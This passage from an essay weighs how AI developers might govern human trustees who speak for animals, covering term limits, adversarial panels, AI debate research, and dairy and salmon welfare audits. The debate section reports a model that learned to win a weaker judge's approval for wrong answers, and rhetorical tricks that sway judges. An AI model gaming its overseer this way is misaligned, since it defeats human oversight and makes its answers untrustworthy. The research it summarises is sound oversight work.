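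Carey and colleagues also describe a "Burkean shift", in which legislators with term limits paid less attention to the voters in their own districts and more to other concerns. Niemi and Rulison cite evidence that these legislators also knew less about the issues and spent less time on lawmaking.

Legislators also did somewhat less work once term limits barred them from running again. In 14 states, legislators in their last permitted term missed about 12.7% of votes instead of 10%, sponsored about 6% fewer bills, and did about 8% less committee work. These figures compare legislators with themselves in earlier terms and allow for changes among their colleagues. Their voting did not become noticeably more extreme or more moderate.

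This suggests that the hope of re-election makes legislators work harder but does little to change their positions. The hope of renewal might affect a trustee's positions more, because most voters barely notice what a state legislator does, whereas a developer deciding whether to renew a trustee's contract would probably know every time the trustee had delayed a product.

Niemi and Rulison found no clear evidence that term limits made policy better or worse. The limits also did not bring in more women or more people from outside politics. An AI developer has little reason to expect a term limit alone to improve its trustees' decisions.

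A term limit also does little good if the people it restrains can change it. New York City's voters limited the mayor and the city council to two terms in 1993, and refused to allow a third in 1996. The council allowed one anyway in 2008, by 29 votes to 22, as Mayor Michael Bloomberg neared the end of his second term. Voters restored the old limit in 2010, but officials already in office could still serve three terms. An AI developer should likewise not be able to extend or shorten a trustee's term according to whether it likes the trustee.

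### Staggered terms, single terms and cooling-off periods

Developers could design term limits so that less knowledge is lost when trustees leave. The case for the following designs rests mainly on reasoning, because there is little direct evidence on how well they work for people who represent animals.

Staggered terms prevent everyone from leaving at once. If two members of a 12-person panel leave each year after serving six-year terms, the other ten always have at least a year's experience. Staggering also slows down anyone who tries to take over the panel. A new chief executive who controlled every appointment would fill only six seats in three years and would not have a majority until the fourth. But a reformer would need just as long to replace the majority of a captured panel.

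A single long term, such as six years, removes the pressure to win reappointment and gives a trustee time to learn the job. But the trustee may then answer to nobody, and, judging by the American figures, some would work a little less hard. Publishing attendance and letting an outside body dismiss trustees for neglect would help with both problems.

Cochrane's periodic elections are the main alternative, but whether they are better depends on who votes. A trustee seeking re-election by a new citizens' assembly has a reason to show that the animals are doing well, while one seeking re-election by the developer has a reason to keep quiet about the developer's mistakes.

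A cooling-off period bars former trustees from working for organisations affected by their decisions for a year or two. Term limits make this more important because they force every trustee to find something else to do. Niemi and Rulison report that American legislators who reached their limit often moved to other political posts. For animal trustees, the ban should cover farm technology companies, laboratories, advocacy groups and the developer itself. A company could still hire a trustee after the ban, but a two-year wait would make it harder to reward a favourable decision with a job.

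The ban may lead good candidates to turn the job down. Someone who understands both shrimps and AI may have no other way to earn a living for those two years. An outside fund could pay former trustees while they wait. If the developer paid them directly, it would keep some of the influence the ban was meant to remove.

Nine of the 15 states had a different kind of waiting period, which let legislators stand again after two or four years away. A developer could use the same rule to bring back experienced trustees. But a trustee who hoped to return would again have a reason to please whoever made the appointments.

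### The agenda, the briefing and the staff

Random selection and term limits determine who serves and for how long, but not what they discuss. Before the RSPCA's assembly met, the public suggested about 250 ideas online. The organisers tested these in national polls and used the most popular ones to shape the agenda, and a nine-member advisory group helped choose the topics. This kept the charity from setting the agenda alone. But choosing topics by popularity probably favours pets over shrimps. Four of the 15 recommendations were about pets and seven were about farming, even though more than a billion chickens are reared and slaughtered each year, a figure that struck one member.

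An AI developer could narrow a randomly selected panel's agenda, for example by never asking the panel whether a product should be sold at all. The panel should therefore be able to add its own questions and to refuse to approve a product until it has discussed them.

The briefing may matter more than the agenda. In *Deliberative Democracy in Action* (2018), the political theorist Robert Garner reviewed several forums on animal protection. Participants tended to move toward supporting more protection, but the change came from the information they received, which organisers could have provided without discussion. McKeown's experience fits this. He had known about little beyond puppy farming and caged hens, and he says the 18 speakers and the small-group discussions helped shape his views.

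Information can therefore reduce the shared bias in the formula, but it can also increase it. If egg companies chose all the speakers, 44 honest people might endorse cages, and the lottery would make their verdict look independent. The consultancy that the RSPCA hired to run its assembly helped select the speakers. There is no evidence that it chose them unfairly, but a developer should at least let members call speakers of their own, and could also have opposing sides prepare the briefing.

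Staff gain influence when members are inexperienced. Legislators with term limits hired more experienced staff, and in California their bills became broader and more complex, perhaps because staff did more of the drafting. In Sweden, lay members of animal ethics committees depended on scientists to explain the experiments, even though they had reserved seats. People drawn by lottery for a few weekends would depend on their staff for almost everything, including explanations of what the model does and summaries of their own discussions from the day before.

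Facilitators at the RSPCA's assembly used AI tools to help summarise the discussions. If a developer's panel did the same with the developer's own model, the model would be helping to write a review of itself. The panel should choose its own software and employ its own staff, on contracts that the developer cannot end. Members should check each summary against a recording before they vote on it.

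## Panels that argue opposing cases

Fair-minded panelists chosen by lottery can still hear only one side of a case. An adversarial panel guards against this by assigning opponents to argue competing cases before a separate decider. No AI developer is known to run one for animals. The evidence on such panels comes from business decisions, consciousness research and debates between AI systems, so applying it to animals' trustees is an inference.

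### How such a panel would work

Opponents can argue in three ways. In courtroom-style argument, each side tries to persuade a judge or jury. With an assigned critic, or devil's advocate, one group member has the job of attacking whatever the others favour. In an adversarial collaboration, the opponents agree in advance on a test that would settle their dispute, and publish the result whichever side it supports.

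Whichever form an AI panel used, a clerk whom the developer can't dismiss should set the question and assign the sides, since a developer that picked both sides could choose a weak opponent. Each side would disclose who funds it, any evidence it knows of that hurts its case, and what result would change its mind.

The people who decide should have no stake in the answer, and they could be chosen by lottery. There should be several of them, because the decision depends a lot on who makes it. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) fitted simple models to individual judges' decisions and found that a model of one judge predicted other judges' decisions badly. Two of the judges disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger.

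The developer would then receive a record containing the question, both cases, the facts that both sides accept, the decision and the reasons for it. The record should also give the wording of any principle, labelling instruction or test question that follows from the decision. It should include dissent, because a developer that received only the majority's conclusions would not know that anyone disagreed. For example, the European Food Safety Authority's opinion on farmed salmon noted a minority view that the opinion was incomplete without general chapters on fish welfare, biology and farming (EFSA, 2008).

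### Assigned critics and sincere ones

Appointing a critic takes the fewest resources of the three forms and seems better than having no critic. *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (Valacich and Schwenk) summarises more than 20 years of research on devil's advocacy and on dialectical inquiry, in which a group debates two plans built on opposite assumptions. Both techniques led to better group performance than expert advice without conflict. Researchers disagreed about which was better, so Schwenk (1989) pooled the studies in *A meta‐analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry* to try to resolve the dispute. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (Stone, Sivitanides and Magro) later compared 25 groups and found that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions but took longer.

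The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether it matters if critics believe what they argue. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) includes her account of one experiment, in which participants discussed how much compensation someone should receive. The researchers had scripted everyone else's arguments. Each participant learned that two others also favoured a low sum. In some groups, another person argued for a high sum, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical, but the devil's advocate mostly led people to think of more support for what they already believed.

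In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) then looked at the number and quality of the solutions people proposed. Sincere dissent again worked better, even when participants knew that the devil's advocate really held the assigned view. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

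People tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer. In a study of 201 employees and managers working in groups of three, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey also found that groups whose members really disagreed resisted this tendency better than groups that had appointed a devil's advocate.

None of these experiments concerned animals, but they suggest fairly clearly that panels should recruit sincere opponents. A panel of animal advocates who all want fish farms to keep fewer fish should bring in a fish farmer instead of asking one of its own members to argue the farmer's case. Sincere opponents usually have a salary or a cause at stake, which is a good reason to let them argue but have other people decide.

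### Agreeing on the test first

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted adversarial collaboration because he was frustrated with scholars who talked past each other and cited only the evidence that suited them. *Bioethics and the value of disagreement* lists four steps: find the exact point of disagreement, agree on what evidence would resolve it, work together to gather it, and publish jointly, whatever the result.

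The best-known recent example is *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), which tested two rival theories. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly a network influences itself, and is located mainly toward the back of the cortex. According to global neuronal workspace theory, it arises when the brain broadcasts information widely, with the prefrontal cortex, at the front, playing a large part. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on what would count as a pass or a failure, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data.

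The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each while researchers recorded their brain activity. The workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image disappeared, and integrated information theory predicted lasting synchrony among areas at the back of the brain. The researchers found neither, though each theory passed some other tests. The neutral researchers published their own interpretation and let each side add a reply, but they did not name a winner.

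Kahneman told the team early on that the results would probably not change anyone's mind, according to Monash Lens' *How does consciousness work?* A follow-up in monkeys and mice shows how a side can adjust its predictions after a failure. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) does not treat the burst when the image disappears as a direct prediction of the workspace theory, as it was before. The theory now predicts the burst only if the subject notices the disappearance. That may be a fair clarification, but a panel should keep the original wording of each prediction so that deciders can see what changed.

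This follow-up won't settle which animals are conscious, because its protocol assumes that the monkeys and mice consciously perceive what they see and hear. It is designed to find which brain activity goes with that perception, and it looks at parts of the cortex that fish don't have. It also involves putting electrodes into the animals' brains, and a trustee for animals would have to ask whether the findings justify doing that.

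Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, heard from 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 adversarial collaborations. Most found them harder than ordinary research but thought they produced better work. Serious conflict was rare. Scholars seldom abandoned their theories, though many developed a more detailed view of the problem. The sample probably makes the method look better than it is, because nobody who had given up on a collaboration replied.

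Cost is another obstacle. The Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Our Structured Adversarial Collaboration Projects* describes a $30 million initiative built around up to five such projects on consciousness. An AI panel couldn't spend nearly that much on each question about hens or fish, but it could make both sides write down a test before they argue, even if the test is only a search of existing farm records.

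### AI debates before weaker judges

AI debate experiments are a better place than courts to measure how well two-sided argument works, because the correct answer is often known in the experiments but not in most trials. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge, either a human or a weaker AI, on the theory that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. By 2024 the results were mixed. Debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, but without that advantage it didn't reliably beat letting the judge answer alone.

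The largest recent test with people is more encouraging. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked 507 people about little-known scientific and technical subjects. About half began with a mistaken belief. Claude Opus 4.5 either wrote both sides of a debate or argued for one answer as a lone adviser.

| How people decided | Correct before | Correct after |
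|---|---|---|
| Alone, with one adviser arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Alone, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| By majority vote, after a debate | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| By a vote weighted by confidence, after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate clearly helped, unlike one-sided advice. But 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, so a panel shouldn't treat one person's verdict after a debate as final. AI judges gained less. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but three small open models got worse, only one of them significantly.

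*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may explain part of this. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged it. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. Five pairings are too few to prove a general rule, but the results suggest that an animal panel should check claims before adding more rounds of argument.

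Debate can also help during a model's training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on maths problems by rewarding it whenever a weaker model, the judge, approved its answer. Without a critic, the model learned to win approval for wrong answers. Adding a critic kept the judge accurate for much longer and raised the peak share of correct answers from 72.6% to 74.7%. However, a critic with no length limit won almost every time, because the judge was biased toward long answers. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved this, but left the critic less room to explain.

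Some researchers want the debaters to cooperate instead. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two AI systems looked for the crux of their disagreement and could change sides. The judge was right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after an ordinary debate. The method assumes honest participants, so it would suit two scientists better than a paid lobbyist and a campaigner.

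All these experiments used questions with known answers, but nobody knows how much crowding bothers a salmon. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) used subjective questions, which are closer to this case, and found that AI debaters are more persuasive when they argue for what they already believe. If this holds for questions about animals, an AI that gives fish little weight by default would be a poor advocate for them. A developer could use AI to find weaknesses in both cases, but people who hold each view should present the case for it.

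### Should a fish-farm AI count crowding as a cost?

Suppose a developer is building an AI that advises salmon farms, and has to decide whether the AI should treat higher stocking density (the weight of fish in each cubic metre of water) as harmful to the fish. If it does, it will sometimes advise a farm to keep fewer fish even when keeping more would be profitable.

Compassion in World Farming, a campaign group, asks for a stocking density of 10 kg per cubic metre for salmon. A cage of 10,000 cubic metres would then hold 100 tonnes, compared with 250 tonnes at 25 kg per cubic metre. A farm would need two and a half times as much cage space to produce the same weight of fish.

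The research doesn't support a simple rule for stocking density. Adult salmon in sea cages ate less and grew more slowly above 26.5 kg per cubic metre. But young salmon in tanks had more skin and fin damage at both 15 kg and 35 kg, and fought more at 15 kg. In some land-based systems, harm appeared only above 75 kg. EFSA lists density among the main factors in salmon welfare, along with water quality, diet and sorting the fish by size, and its experts stressed that these factors interact. Akhtar notes in *New study reveals there’s no “golden stocking density”* that too few fish can also cause harm, for example by keeping gilthead seabream from feeding properly.

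Each side would have to produce the following:

| | Side that wants density counted | Side that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Crowding harms salmon even in clean water | Crowding matters only through water quality and feeding |
| Awkward evidence to explain | More fighting among young salmon at 15 kg than at higher densities | Slower growth among adults above 26.5 kg |
| Records to hand over | All the studies behind its limit, including unfavourable ones | Deaths and injuries on all its farms, including the worst |
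| Estimate to supply | How much better off each fish would be | What the extra space would cost, by size of farm |
| Result that would change its mind | No extra injuries in crowded cages with good water | More injuries in crowded cages with good water |

The sides may agree on more than they expect. Djurens Rätt (2026), a Swedish animal rights group, wants stricter rules for each species, and reports that Swedish law already requires density to suit the species and the farming conditions. Farmers make a related point about their own circumstances. When the European Commission reported on fish welfare, FEAP (2026), which represents European fish farmers, objected that advanced stunning equipment is too expensive for thousands of small firms and impractical on small boats in rough seas. That dispute was about slaughter, but the farmers' side could similarly argue that a large company can add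 cages more easily than a family farm can.

Once the clerk has removed what both sides accept, they still disagree about whether crowding hurts salmon when the water is good. They could design a test in which a farm stocks similar cages at 10, 18 and 26 kg, with the same feed and oxygen. They would agree beforehand on which injuries to count and how large an increase would settle the question. The European Commission (2026) calls for better use of data on farmed fish, so existing records may not be good enough to answer it.

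The test could take a year or more, and the developer may want to release its system sooner, so the deciders could write a temporary ruling. Under that ruling, the AI would treat densities above 26.5 kg per cubic metre as bad for the welfare of adult salmon in sea cages, and tell the farmer so. It would not apply that figure to young salmon, trout or seabream, or assume that emptier cages are always better.

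The deciders should also acknowledge in the ruling that 26.5 kg is the point where salmon eat less and grow more slowly, which farmers care about anyway, and that the fish might begin to suffer well below it. They would call the limit provisional, record how each of them voted, and name the test result that would reopen the question. The instructions would be specific enough for the developer to turn into test questions, such as whether the AI mentions welfare when a manager asks about stocking a cage at 30 kg.

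### Where the procedure can fail

The farmers' side could probably afford vets, economists and lawyers, while a small fish charity might send one overworked scientist. The developer could pay into a fund, managed by an outside body, that gives both sides the same budget. Both should also have the same page limit and the same access to the farm data and the AI. A page limit, like the word limit Kenton and colleagues used, may stop a side from winning by sheer length, though a complicated case may need a technical appendix for the deciders' own staff to check. Equal budgets won't make up for a gap in experience, so each side should be able to question the other's experts.

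Two well-matched sides can still ignore the same animals. Many salmon farms keep wrasse or lumpfish to eat the lice off the salmon, and salmon feed often contains small wild-caught fish. The farmers and the salmon's advocates might settle on a stocking density without mentioning any of these other fish. A third advocate could speak for every affected animal that neither side has mentioned, and the deciders could refuse to rule until they had a list of those animals. Nobody appears to have tested this.

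Rhetorical tricks can also help the wrong side win a debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each judged a debate between AI systems about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used extra length, needless jargon, faulty logic or a strategically placed first impression. These tricks moved verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was right. The researchers had kept only debates that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary slanted arguments may have less effect. Speaking order mattered more. People were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second.

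Professional training may not protect the deciders either. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews experiments in which irrelevant numbers and the framing of a question swayed jurors and professional judges. Order effects are the easiest to remove, because both sides can submit written cases at the same time and half of the deciders can read them in the opposite order. Liu and colleagues also suggest checklists that make judges consider the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections before they choose. In their study, people who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Careful people may pay more attention to such evidence, so telling everyone to do it might help less than this gap suggests. For fish, a checklist could have deciders consider what happened to the animals at each density before judging which side argued better.

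Deciders may also be tempted to split the difference, which rewards exaggeration. If one side asks for a limit of 15 kg and the other for 35 kg, the midpoint is 25 kg. The first side can bring it down to 20 kg by asking for 5 kg instead. One remedy is to make the deciders choose between two complete proposals, so that an extreme proposal is more likely to lose. But the right density might lie between the two proposals, so the deciders should be free to choose a third number if they can cite evidence about the fish that supports it.

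Pressure to agree can do similar damage. When Carro and colleagues made panels of three identical AI judges reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Panels that began with mostly well-informed judges lost the most, falling from 93% to 82%. People who discussed a debate without having to agree did no better after the discussion than before. So the deciders on an animal panel should vote privately before they talk, and give the developer the vote count even if it is as close as seven to five.

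## Auditing trustees against measured animal welfare

When a panel of trustees votes seven to five to limit crowding in salmon cages, the vote records what the trustees believe about salmon. To find out whether the salmon fared better afterwards, somebody has to measure their welfare and compare the result with what the trustees expected. Farm inspectors already measure animal welfare, but nobody seems to have used their measurements to judge the people who spoke for the animals. The case for doing so comes from studies of how badly people read animals and from audits of farms and factories.

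### Lame cows that farmers don't count

Farmers see their cows every day and lame cows limp visibly, so lameness is a fair test of how well people know their own animals. For *Working towards a reduction in cattle lameness* (2010), Leach, Whay and colleagues visited 222 dairy farms in England and Wales and asked each farmer how many cows were lame that day. The researchers then scored every cow in the milking herd from 0 (sound) to 3 (severely lame) as it left the parlour. The farmers' estimates averaged 6.9%, but the researchers found that an average of 36% of cows per farm were lame. Only three farmers gave a higher figure than the researchers.

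Managers on 12 Czech farms did about as badly in *Farm managers underestimate lameness prevalence in Czech dairy herds* (Šárová, Stěhulová and colleagues, 2011). On average they estimated that 6% of their cows were lame, when a trained observer found about 31%. Their estimates had no correlation with the observer's figures, so they didn't help to identify the worst farms. The British farmers' estimates were a little more useful, with a moderate correlation of 0.46. The Czech paper also cites two earlier studies, one of them by Helen Whay, in which observers recorded 2.5 to 5 times as much lameness as managers estimated.

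Part of the gap comes from what people mean by "lame". Farmers often reserve the word for severe cases, according to Sadiq, Ramanoon and colleagues (2019), in *Dairy Farmers’ Perceptions of and Actions in Relation to Lameness Management*. The British farmers' average estimate was close to the 5.4% of cows that were severely lame. But a shared definition doesn't close the gap. In *Lameness in Beef Cattle*, farmers who knew the researcher's scoring system still gave estimates 6 percentage points too low on average, compared with 7 points for those who didn't.

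*German Farmers' Awareness of Lameness in Their Dairy Herds* (Jensen, Oehm and colleagues, 2022) compared farmers' estimates of how many of their cows were lame or did not walk soundly with vets' scores for nearly 85,000 cows on about 750 farms. The typical farmer's estimate was between a quarter and just under half of the vets' figure, depending on the region. More educated farmers did no better. Farmers who fully agreed that they were satisfied with their herd's health noticed less of the lameness, as did farmers who agreed that seeing a cow in pain affected them. Jensen and colleagues tested 21 factors, so the result about seeing a cow in pain could be chance, but it is a reason to be wary of choosing trustees by how much they say they care.

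Sheep farmers did much better. King and Green, in *Assessment of farmer recognition and reporting of lameness in adults*, visited 35 English farms and found that all the farmers could recognise lame sheep and only slightly under-reported them. Leach, Paul and colleagues, in *Reducing lameness in dairy herds*, report that dairy farmers who joined a project to reduce lameness became better at detecting it and less tolerant of it. But FVE, a federation of European vets, warns that simply telling farmers how many of their cows are lame rarely changes what they do.

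An AI developer's trustee would usually know less about a herd than the farmer does, and might have to rely on the farmer's figures. If the British averages applied, an AI system for managing dairy farms could leave more than a third of the cows lame while its trustee read reports that 7% were.

### Observers who see what they expect

Training people to score animals doesn't stop them from seeing what they expect. In *Observer bias in animal behaviour research*, Tuyttens, de Graaf and colleagues (2014) trained veterinary students in three scoring methods and showed them the same recordings twice, slightly altered the second time so the students wouldn't recognise them. The students got correct information about the animals on one viewing and false information on the other.

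Students saw a higher ratio of friendly to hostile contacts among pigs when they thought breeders had selected the pigs for sociability. They scored cattle as panting harder when they thought the air was 5 °C warmer than it was. They also saw more positive and fewer negative emotions in hens they thought came from an organic farm, and the size of this effect was related to each student's existing opinion of organic farming. Experienced researchers might do better than students, but a trustee with strong views on organic farms could easily make the same mistake.

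Researchers seem to underestimate how much their expectations bias their own results. In *Opinion of applied ethologists on expectation bias*, Tuyttens, Stadig and colleagues (2016) found that scientists at a 2014 congress on animal behaviour thought expectations affected their peers' results more than their own. The usual remedy is blinding, or keeping observers from knowing which animals got which treatment. *Research Methods for the Analysis of Visual Emotion Cues in Animals*, a 2025 workshop report, cites a review of animal behaviour studies from before 2012, in which only 6.3% had blinded any part of the work. Practice may have improved since then.

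People without training rely heavily on an animal's surroundings to judge how it feels. Holly Molinaro and Clive Wynne, of Arizona State University, filmed a dog in situations they expected it to like, such as being offered a treat, and to dislike, such as meeting a vacuum cleaner. When viewers could see the whole scene, they rated the dog as happier in the pleasant situations. When the researchers edited out everything except the dog, the average ratings no longer differed between the two kinds of situation.

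The researchers then combined the dog's reaction to one situation with footage of another. ASU News' *Think you understand your dog?* (2025) describes two clips in which the dog behaves identically, but viewers called it agitated when it seemed to be reacting to a vacuum cleaner, and happy and calm when it seemed to be reacting to its leash. Yet most participants believed they were judging the dog's behaviour, according to Faunalytics' *People Judge Dog Emotions By Situations, Not Signals*. People with more experience of dogs were less likely to notice negative emotions.

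The participants were American students, and the researchers didn't establish what the dog felt. The experiments therefore show what people rely on, but not how often they are wrong. Relying on context is often sensible, since most dogs like walks, but it fails when an animal is miserable in pleasant surroundings. A trustee who visits a farm and sees hens on green grass may assume they are content and miss the signs of illness.

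According to *Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition*, biased observation is more likely when the thing measured has no clear definition, when it is hard to see, when scoring it takes judgment, and when the observer has an interest in the result. All four conditions apply to trustees who assess their own recommendations, so other people should do the measuring, without knowing which farms followed the trustees' advice. Where possible, they should score video with the background removed.

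### What assessors can measure

Welfare indicators fall into four broad kinds, and each can mislead in its own way:

| Kind of indicator | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Injury and disease | The share of cows that limp | A healthy animal may still be bored or afraid |
| Behaviour | How easily a cow lies down | The same behaviour can have several causes |
| Preference and effort tests | How heavy a door a hen will push to reach a nest | She can choose only among the options she gets, and can't foresee disease |
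| Physiological signs | Stress hormones in blood | Exercise and excitement can raise them too |

In an effort test, researchers make the door to a nest heavier until the hen gives up, then compare that weight with the most she will push to reach food after some hours without eating. If the two weights are close, the nest clearly matters to her. Such tests are the closest a trustee can come to taking instructions from a hen, but they don't cover risks she doesn't know about.

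Assessors can also measure the animals' surroundings, such as the amount of space or bedding. That is quicker and causes fewer arguments, but good surroundings don't guarantee that the animals do well. *On-farm Animal Welfare Assessments and Audits in the UK* (Whay, 2008) describes a comparison of dairy farms inside and outside the RSPCA's Freedom Food scheme, the forerunner of RSPCA Assured. Cows on the scheme's farms had more lameness, more injured hocks (the large joints of the hind legs) and more trouble standing up, but they did better on udder infections, cleanliness and body condition.

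The farms had chosen whether to join, so the comparison doesn't prove that the scheme caused either result. It does show that a farm can meet a welfare charity's standards and still have many lame cows. A trustee who persuades a developer to have its AI recommend deeper bedding could make a similar mistake by counting only how often the AI does so, so the audit should also check the cows' legs.

Measuring everything would be too expensive. *Welfare of broilers on farm*, a scientific review about chickens raised for meat, uses the term "iceberg indicators" for measures that reflect several welfare problems at once. Auditors could begin with a few of these and investigate further where the results were bad.

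### From the barn to a Welfare Quality score

The best-known protocol in Europe is Welfare Quality, which grew out of a research project funded by the European Commission. For dairy cows it uses 30 indicators, most of them assessed on the animals, according to *Animal-based welfare indicators for dairy cows and their validity and practicality*. The same review says there is no gold standard for evaluating welfare, so nobody can check the protocol's results against a known right answer.

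The Czech study used Welfare Quality's method for lameness. An observer picked 40 to 80 cows at random before seeing them walk, then watched each one walk and scored her 0 (not lame), 1 (moderately lame) or 2 (severely lame). The protocol combines the share of cows with each score with many other observations. *Integrative Multivariate Analysis of Milk Biomarkers, Productive Performance, and Animal Welfare Indicators* lists some of them, including how long a cow takes to lie down, whether she hits anything as she does, how dirty her udder is, whether she is very thin and how often cows butt one another.

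The protocol combines the measures into 12 criteria, such as absence of injuries, and the criteria into four principles: good feeding, good housing, good health and appropriate behaviour. The scores on the four principles determine whether the farm is rated Excellent, Enhanced, Acceptable or Not Classified.

Each step adds uncertainty. The Czech observer's sample was meant to give a lameness rate within 10 percentage points of the herd's true rate nine times out of ten. That is enough to distinguish a farm with 10% lameness from one with 40%. But if a trustee's advice reduced lameness from 30% to 25%, the audit would need before-and-after samples of that size from about 13 farms to distinguish the fall clearly from sampling error. It would need more farms if the advice worked better on some than on others.

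Observers also disagree. *On farm welfare assessment in cattle* judges many of Welfare Quality's measures valid, reliable and practical enough to use, but says that considerable challenges remain. In the German study, where the vets mostly used a different scale with five levels, 21 vets who had trained with photographs and videos met three times to score the same cows. Their agreement was between 0.4 and 0.6, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect.

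*Intra- and Inter-Observer Reliability of Qualitative Behaviour Assessments of Housed Sheep* points out that observers' standards can also drift, because people change their understanding of a definition without noticing. If a strict vet visited the farms that followed one trustee's advice and a lenient vet visited the others, the audit would be comparing vets. Auditors should assign vets to farms at random and have them rescore some old videos every few months.

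Researchers have criticised the final step, which combines the scores, more than the measures themselves. *A New, Practical Animal Welfare Assessment for Dairy Farmers* applied the protocol to 60 farms, chosen so that a third seemed bad, a third average and a third good. The protocol rated 52 Acceptable, five Enhanced, three Not Classified and none Excellent. Some farms may have been misjudged when they were chosen, but the underlying measurements also differed substantially between farms. A trustee's advice might therefore turn a bad farm into a good one without changing the farm's rating.

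The choice of calculation was also partly circular. Welfare Quality's designers compared several ways of sorting farms into categories and kept the one that best matched observers' general impressions. That is a reasonable check when no gold standard exists, but it reintroduces the impressions that measurement was supposed to replace.

Combined scores can also let good results hide bad ones. *Developing an Animal Welfare Assessment Protocol for Cows* notes that good health may offset a poor environment, and that Welfare Quality tried to rule out such trade-offs but didn't fully succeed. *Using Expert Elicitation to Abridge the Welfare Quality® Protocol* reports the criticism that a few measures have too much effect on the result. It proposes a simpler index based on six measures, including lameness, thinness and deaths. The index multiplies the percentage of the herd with each problem by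 a severity score from experts and adds the products.

This makes the trade-offs easy to see. In an invented example, lameness has a severity of 5 and hairless patches have a severity of 1. A herd with 10% lame cows and 60% with hairless patches scores 5 × 10 + 1 × 60 = 110. A herd with 22% lame cows and no hairless patches also scores 110. Raising the severity of lameness to 8 changes the scores to 140 and 176, which makes the second herd clearly worse. Between 14 and 17 trained users of the protocol supplied the real severity scores, and a different group might have chosen others. An audit of trustees should therefore publish every measure separately, so that a trustee can't offset more lameness with fewer hairless patches.

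### Cameras, sensors and milk samples

An inspector sees a herd for a few hours, often after the farmer has had time to prepare. Cameras and motion sensors can monitor it all year, and many dairy farms already send milk for testing every month. The 2025 study of milk biomarkers combined milk tests with Welfare Quality visits covering 3,377 cows. If a milk test could reliably detect poor welfare, an auditor could check thousands of farms without visiting them. But a test that detects illness might still miss fear or boredom.

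Automated systems usually learn from examples that people have scored, so they don't avoid human error. A camera system trained on farmers' records would probably learn to ignore moderate lameness, as many farmers do. Vets' scores would be better, but they vary too. *Varying image assessment of pecking injuries in Turkeys while performing repetitions*, another 2025 study, examined how people's scores for injuries in photographs changed when they repeated the task. The workshop report on emotion cues adds that researchers who concentrate on animals' faces may miss more important signals from their bodies. A system that learned to read faces from those researchers would miss those signals too.

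An auditor can correct for a camera's errors if their rates are known. Let *s* be the share of lame cows that the camera flags, *f* the share of sound cows that it flags by mistake, and *r* the share of the whole herd that it flags. The true share of lame cows is then:

(*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

With *s* at 80% and *f* at 10%, the camera would flag 31% of a herd in which 30% were lame, so its estimate would look nearly perfect. If lameness then fell to 5%, the camera would still flag 13.5%. Someone reading the raw figures would think lameness had fallen by a little over half, when it had fallen by five-sixths. The formula recovers both true values, but only while the error rates stay the same. Mud, poor light or a different breed could change them, so vets would still need to check a sample of cows on each farm.

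An AI that manages a barn and also reports on the animals is evaluating its own work. The auditor needs separate cameras or direct access to the raw video, on terms the farm can't cancel.

### Scoring a trustee's forecasts

An audit of a trustee checks whether the trustee was right about what would reduce lameness in cows. A farm inspection can't establish this alone, because it only shows whether the cows are lame. A trustee who gave useless advice only to well-run farms could look better in inspections than one whose advice helped the worst farms.

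To tell these apart, the auditor needs each trustee to write down what they expect before the results are known. The trustees might propose that a dairy AI recommend softer bedding. Farms chosen by lottery would get the AI with the new instruction first, and the others would keep the old version for a year. Each trustee would state the probability of several outcomes, each defined as a difference between the two groups. Blinded assessors would then measure the cows' welfare.

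The Brier score turns the forecasts into a number. The auditor records an outcome as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, squares the gap between each forecast and its outcome, and averages the squares. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. An invented example with two trustees might look like this:

| Outcome on farms with the new instruction | Result | First trustee | Second trustee |
|---|---|---|---|
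| Lameness at least 5 points lower | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Half as many hock injuries | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Fewer udder infections | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Brier score | | 0.247 | 0.19 |

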